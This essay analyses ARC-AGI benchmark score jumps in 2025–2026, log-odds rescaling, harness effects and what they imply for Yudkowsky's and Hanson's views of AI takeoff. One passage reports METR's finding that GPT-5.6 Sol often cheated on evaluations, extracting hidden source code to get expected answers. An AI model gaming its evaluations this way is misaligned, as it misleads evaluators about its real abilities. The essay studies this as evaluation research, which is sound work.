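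ARC-AGI-4's designers can't wait that long, and its subject, invention, is hard to reconcile with Chollet's rule that the tasks should be easy for ordinary people. Few people ever prove a theorem or devise a training method, so testing invention at that level would rule out a comparison between AI and the public. If the designers keep the tasks within the public's reach, they will have to test a more modest kind of invention, such as making up a tool or a strategy that the player has never seen. Astra already did a little of this when it made up a notation for a single game.

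## Sudden insight or steady accumulation: reading the score jumps

Under ARC Prize's standard harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. A test score can rise much faster or slower than the ability behind it, so this jump is weaker evidence than it seems for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. Yudkowsky expected AI's ability to advance mostly through a few large insights, while Hanson expected many small ones.

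### How steady gains can look like a jump

AI researchers had a similar argument about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined abilities as "emergent" if they are absent in small models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sharp rise became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in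 BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Wei answered that partial credit can be irrelevant, since people usually want the right sum rather than a nearly right one. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that even with gradual scoring, some scores stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many sharp rises, but probably not all. A smooth measure can also warn of a jump only if somebody is tracking it beforehand.

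ARC-AGI-3 has thresholds of its own because a player must finish each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. Suppose that every game has six levels and that a model has the same chance, q, of finishing each level it reaches. It plays as efficiently as the human baseline and stops at its first failure. Its expected score is then (q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵ + 6q⁶) / 21:

| Chance of finishing each level | Expected score |
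|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 48% | 8.0% |
| 74% | 30.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 80.3% |

I chose the chances so that the scores come out close to the actual records from March to November.

The gain from 20% to 48% adds fewer than seven points to the score, while the smaller gain from 74% to 90% adds 34. Real games differ in length and difficulty, but the scoring understates early progress and exaggerates later progress. This doesn't explain the whole rise, since even in this example the chance of finishing a level goes from 10% to 90%.

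A test also reveals little about progress when scores are near its floor or ceiling. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covered two new models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%, which looked like no progress since March. On ARC-AGI-1, the best models have stayed at 98.5% since June, so a major advance since then wouldn't show up on that test.

Release dates also create jumps in the scores. A company's models may improve a little every week, but outsiders see only the versions it releases. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score reflects everything OpenAI changed between the two.

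Harnesses can hide an ability that a model already has. While Sol's official score was 7.8%, OpenAI pointed out that it had beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, so Sol may have known similar rules, but it could evidently play a long and partly new game. OpenAI added that a harness that dropped the model's reasoning had also caused a low public score before.

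Spending more can also raise a score, though it doesn't always. o3-preview gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 by using 172 times as much computation. Astra's cheapest run under the standard harness, at $26,098, also scored highest. A model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns, so a better result can cost less.

### The ARC-AGI-3 record in log-odds

One way to reduce the distortion near the floor and the ceiling is to convert each score s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). A score of 50% becomes 0, lower scores become negative, and each increase of 0.7 doubles the ratio of s to 1 − s. The records under the standard harness look like this:

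| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds | Change | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 | | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 | 1.1 | 68 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 | 1.7 | 38 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 40 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 68 |

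The 32-point gain from Opus 5 to Astra, the largest in ordinary percentages, is now slightly smaller than the two before it. Without Opus 4.8, the changes are 2.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 0.9, which suggests an early breakthrough followed by diminishing returns. Including Opus 4.8 removes the large first step, so the shape of the curve depends on a single run that scored 1.5%.

Even after the rescaling, there was a burst of progress in the summer. Between 1 June and 2 September the record rose by about 1.5 every 30 days, compared with 0.5 in the spring and 0.4 in the autumn.

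The burst may have begun earlier than the table suggests. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize put Anthropic's Fable-class models at around 20%. ARC Prize dates Claude Fable 5 to 9 June but lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. If Fable 5 could already score around 20% when it came out, it was well ahead of the record Sol set a month later. Most of the burst would then have come in early June, with the release of a new class of model, and the rest of the summer would look more gradual.

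Combining the companies' results also makes progress look smoother than it was at either one. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 to 7.8% with Sol and 62.7% with Astra, two jumps of about 3.0 each in log-odds. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra gained only another 0.3.

Changes to the software around a model had effects of similar size. OpenAI's two settings raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds, which is as much as the record gained between Opus 5 and Astra. Zeng and colleagues reported that the Schema harness, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, took Sol to 95.35% on the same games. That is a gain of 4.9 from 13.3% with no change to the weights, compared with 4.7 for the official record over the summer. These comparisons are rough because the public and semi-private games may differ in difficulty.

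Log-odds normally describe the chance of success, but RHAE combines how many levels a model finishes with how many actions it takes, so the conversion is only a change of scale. It also exaggerates tiny differences near 0% and 100%. With the provider adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, a difference of 2.7 in log-odds. That is larger than any step in the table, but one run at each setting isn't enough to tell whether the difference is real.

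### Five signs of a large innovation

No rescaling can show why a score rose. Five kinds of evidence would help to distinguish a large innovation from an accumulation of small ones:

- The score breaks the earlier trend. Small improvements should mostly continue at the pace they had before.
- Unrelated tests improve too. An insight in Yudkowsky's sense should help well beyond coloured grids.
- One change accounts for most of the gain. If developers remove it and keep everything else, most of the improvement should disappear.
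- Rivals need a long time to match the result. A quick match suggests that they already had the same idea, or that it was easy to copy once they knew it worked.
- Higher spending doesn't explain the gain. Otherwise, a company may simply have paid for more of an old method.

The three main episodes in the ARC record compare as follows:

| Sign | o3, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-2, 2025–26 | ARC-AGI-3, July–September 2026 |
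|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the trend | Yes, for language models | Not after autumn 2025 | Probably, but the earlier record is short |
| Lifts unrelated tests | Yes | Yes | Unevenly |
| One change explains it | Partly | No | Unknown |
| Long catch-up time | About 11 months | Usually weeks or months | Six to ten weeks |
| Spending doesn't explain it | Only in part | Mostly | Mostly, as far as running costs show |

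### o3 in December 2024

ARC-AGI-1 scores are success rates, so log-odds are better than percentage points for comparing them. In log-odds, GPT-4o's 5% is −2.9, o1-preview's 18% is −1.5, and o3-preview's 75.7% is 1.1. The step from o1-preview to o3-preview, about 2.7, took three months and was nearly twice the one before it. But the best earlier system of any kind, Berman's program search, had already reached 53.6%, and o3-preview improved on it by only 1.0.

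The improvement extended beyond ARC. OpenAI announced that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which runs that test, later measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize credited reasoning systems with a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at a leading university programming contest. It considered these fields much broader than those earlier language models were good at, but still fairly narrow.

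Reinforcement learning on reasoning, the obvious candidate for a single cause, had only a modest effect when it first appeared. o1-preview used it and did only a little better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the gain came between o1 and o3. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had increased both training computation and reasoning at answer time by another factor of ten during that period. Without knowing what else changed, outsiders can't say how much of the gain came from the added computation.

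Rivals took about 11 months to match o3-preview with a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75%. That is a long lead in this field. But o3-preview was an expensive demonstration, and the o3 that customers could buy scored far lower. OpenAI's lead in products was much shorter. By June 2025, ARC Prize was introducing its comparison of the main reasoning systems with the words "There is no clear winner."

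### ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose a long way in moderate steps. The best result went from Berman's 29.4% in 2025 to 37.6%, 54%, 72.9%, 84.6%, 89.2%, 92.5% and then 95.0%. In log-odds, none of these steps is larger than 0.9. The results came from different companies and from independent developers, which is roughly what Hanson would expect.

Mathematics scores rose even faster over part of this period. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and that Fable 5 reached 88%. That is a rise of at least 4.2 in log-odds, compared with 2.6 on ARC-AGI-2, where the same two models scored 37.6% and 89.2%. Epoch AI has revised the FrontierMath tier, so the two mathematics scores may not come from exactly the same problems. Even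 so, the models clearly improved at more than ARC.

No single change explains the gains. Poetiq's refinement loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro, better models then matched that gain without a loop, and offline teams improved through scheduling, memory and program checks. Rivals generally caught up quickly. OpenAI passed Fable 5's 89.2% within a month, and Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 90.4% two weeks after that. In the offline contest, four teams passed 85% in the same year. If the task required a secret ingredient that only one of them had found, the others should have failed.

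Open models were further behind. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1%, about what the best public solver had reached in the first half of the year.

Spending per task explains some of the early score jumps, such as Poetiq's, but not the later ones, since GPT-5.5 beat Poetiq's score at a small fraction of the cost. The later improvement may have come from spending on training instead, but companies don't publish those figures.

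### ARC-AGI-3 from July to September 2026

Progress over the summer was faster than before, but the earlier record is only a few scores below 2%, too few to establish a trend. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, allows a longer comparison. In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best scores on it had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The index is scaled so that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Astra scored 166 about 13 months later, almost exactly in line with that rate.

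Sol scored 162 on the same index in July. A gain of four points in eight weeks is somewhat more than the roughly two that the trend predicts, but far smaller than the change on ARC-AGI-3. Gains on security tests were also smaller. Willison notes that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and Sol 30.3%, a difference of 0.5 in log-odds, compared with 3.0 on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness. On ExploitBench, Astra reached the ceiling of 100%, while Sol scored 78.5%.

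Sol's own jump in July doesn't seem to have been broad either. It scored 18 times as much as GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR estimated Sol's time horizon, the length of task in skilled human working time that it completes half the time, at about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 40.

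METR also warned that its figure was unreliable because Sol often cheated. For example, in one task Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The scoring rule matters as much here as it does on ARC. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

OpenAI hasn't attributed Astra's gain to any single change. It would have to retrain the model without each change in turn to show how much each one contributed. Until somebody does that, it's unclear whether the gain came from one change that matters a great deal for interactive games, such as learning to keep better notes, or from dozens that each matter a little.

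The harness is the only cause of the score jumps that outsiders can isolate. In ARC Prize's tests, the provider adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort. On games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter cut token use by 49%.

Rivals caught up quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5% with an adapter on 13 October, 41 days after Astra. Argon scored only 49.8% under the standard harness, but Faisal's figures show that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed Astra under that harness in 68 days. Six to ten weeks is very little time to discover how a rival's model works, train a new one and test it, so Google and Anthropic had probably been working on similar methods before September.

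That applies only to the leading companies. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in late September, and DeepSeek's best result in October was 5.81%. ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for each score, so some of the gap may come from test conditions. If most of the gap is real, the methods were common to three companies but not yet to the whole industry.

The rise in running costs probably doesn't explain the gain. Opus 4.8's run in June cost about $10,000 and scored 1.5%, while Astra's cost $26,098, about 2.6 times as much, and scored 62.7%. Astra's more expensive runs scored lower than this one. Training costs could still explain a lot of the gain.

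### One large idea and many small ones

The record supports Yudkowsky best if one starts in 2020. For four years, larger models barely improved on ARC-AGI-1. Then companies began to reward models for reasoning their way to correct answers, and within two years models beat all three versions of the test. The basic idea would also nearly fit on the single page that Hanson imagined for big insights. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning with simple checks on the answers was enough to produce long reasoning in its model R1.

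But the page would have been little help in 2019. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one, and reaching that point took years of larger models and better data. Reasoning then had to develop from prompts in 2022 to o1 in 2024, and it needed far more computation before it did well on ARC. Reasoning systems also need knowledge of the subject and a way to check their answers. Providing both is slow, specialised work, and Knoop expected it to produce a "steady drum beat" of results rather than one sudden change.

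Guanghan Ning, whose private games showed a smaller gain for Opus 5 than ARC-AGI-3 did, described a similar pattern in coding. Developers first did well on a few simple benchmarks, then on harder and more varied ones, and eventually built agents that could do real programming. He expected interactive reasoning to develop the same way, as researchers added more unusual cases. On this account, a skill becomes general bit by bit, but scores can still jump sharply on whichever benchmark developers concentrate on first.

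A mixed view fits the evidence better than either extreme. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was one large idea, and many smaller gains in data, computation, memory and engineering followed. If so, the pace of progress should have changed around 2024 and then stayed roughly steady, with rivals close behind once they knew what worked. Epoch AI's index roughly fits this pattern, although the change in pace dates from April 2024, a few months before o1-preview came out.

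METR's time-horizon trend is harder to interpret. The horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but METR's November 2026 report put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The faster rate could reflect the same change of pace or a further acceleration since then, perhaps because AI now does part of the research.

The mixed view is also too easy to defend, because almost any history contains one idea that looks large and many that look small. Two findings would count against it. If OpenAI revealed that a single unpublished change had produced most of Astra's gain and also helped in unrelated fields, that would be a second large idea within two years. If experiments showed that better data and more computation could have produced o3 without reinforcement learning, there would have been no large idea at all.

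### What the readings imply for takeoff

In debates about AI risk, takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An abrupt takeoff would last weeks or months and leave governments and other companies little time to respond.

If progress depends on a few large ideas, ordinary benchmarks may give little warning. The next idea could arrive when companies already have strong models and large data centres, so they could use it on a huge scale almost at once. Computation was a bottleneck between o1 and o3, but it might not be next time. A company that kept the idea secret could also build a lead over its rivals.

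A delay that hardly mattered when AI was improving more slowly could matter a lot now, even if rivals still take the same number of months to catch up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company 41 days ahead has a time horizon about 1.3 times as long as its rival's. With a lead of 11 months, roughly what OpenAI had with o3-preview, its time horizon would be more than eight times as long. This is only an illustration, since o3-preview's lead on ARC-AGI-1 needn't have applied to other work.

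If progress consists of many small gains, it should be easier to predict, and no company is likely to get far ahead through one discovery. But progress of this kind can still be fast. The summer's ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 2% to over 60% in three months, and that rise may have come entirely from small improvements. If AI systems take over more of the work of finding such improvements, they could arrive very quickly without any new insight. Hanson's view is therefore more reassuring about the risk of one project overtaking everyone else than about how much time society has to adjust.

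The mixed view implies that recent trends are a reasonable guide until somebody finds another idea as large as reasoning. A forecaster could assume the pace of 2024 to 2026 will continue for the next year and add some chance of a sharp change. They can't estimate that chance from the ARC record, because it contains at most one clear example of such a change.

The three versions of ARC aren't independent evidence, because the same companies, and often the same models, produced the results on all of them. The designers also look for tasks that current AI does badly on, so scores on each new version start near zero, and any real progress afterwards is likely to look steep. Scores on ordinary tasks that weren't selected this way would probably have risen more gradually.

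ARC also doesn't measure whether better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, which matters most for an abrupt takeoff. A model that solves a new game in half the usual number of moves may still be poor at choosing experiments or judging their results. After testing Astra, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors. Such a test would have to measure how much sooner a research team gets a working result with the newest model than with the previous one, and whether the time saved grows from one generation to the next.
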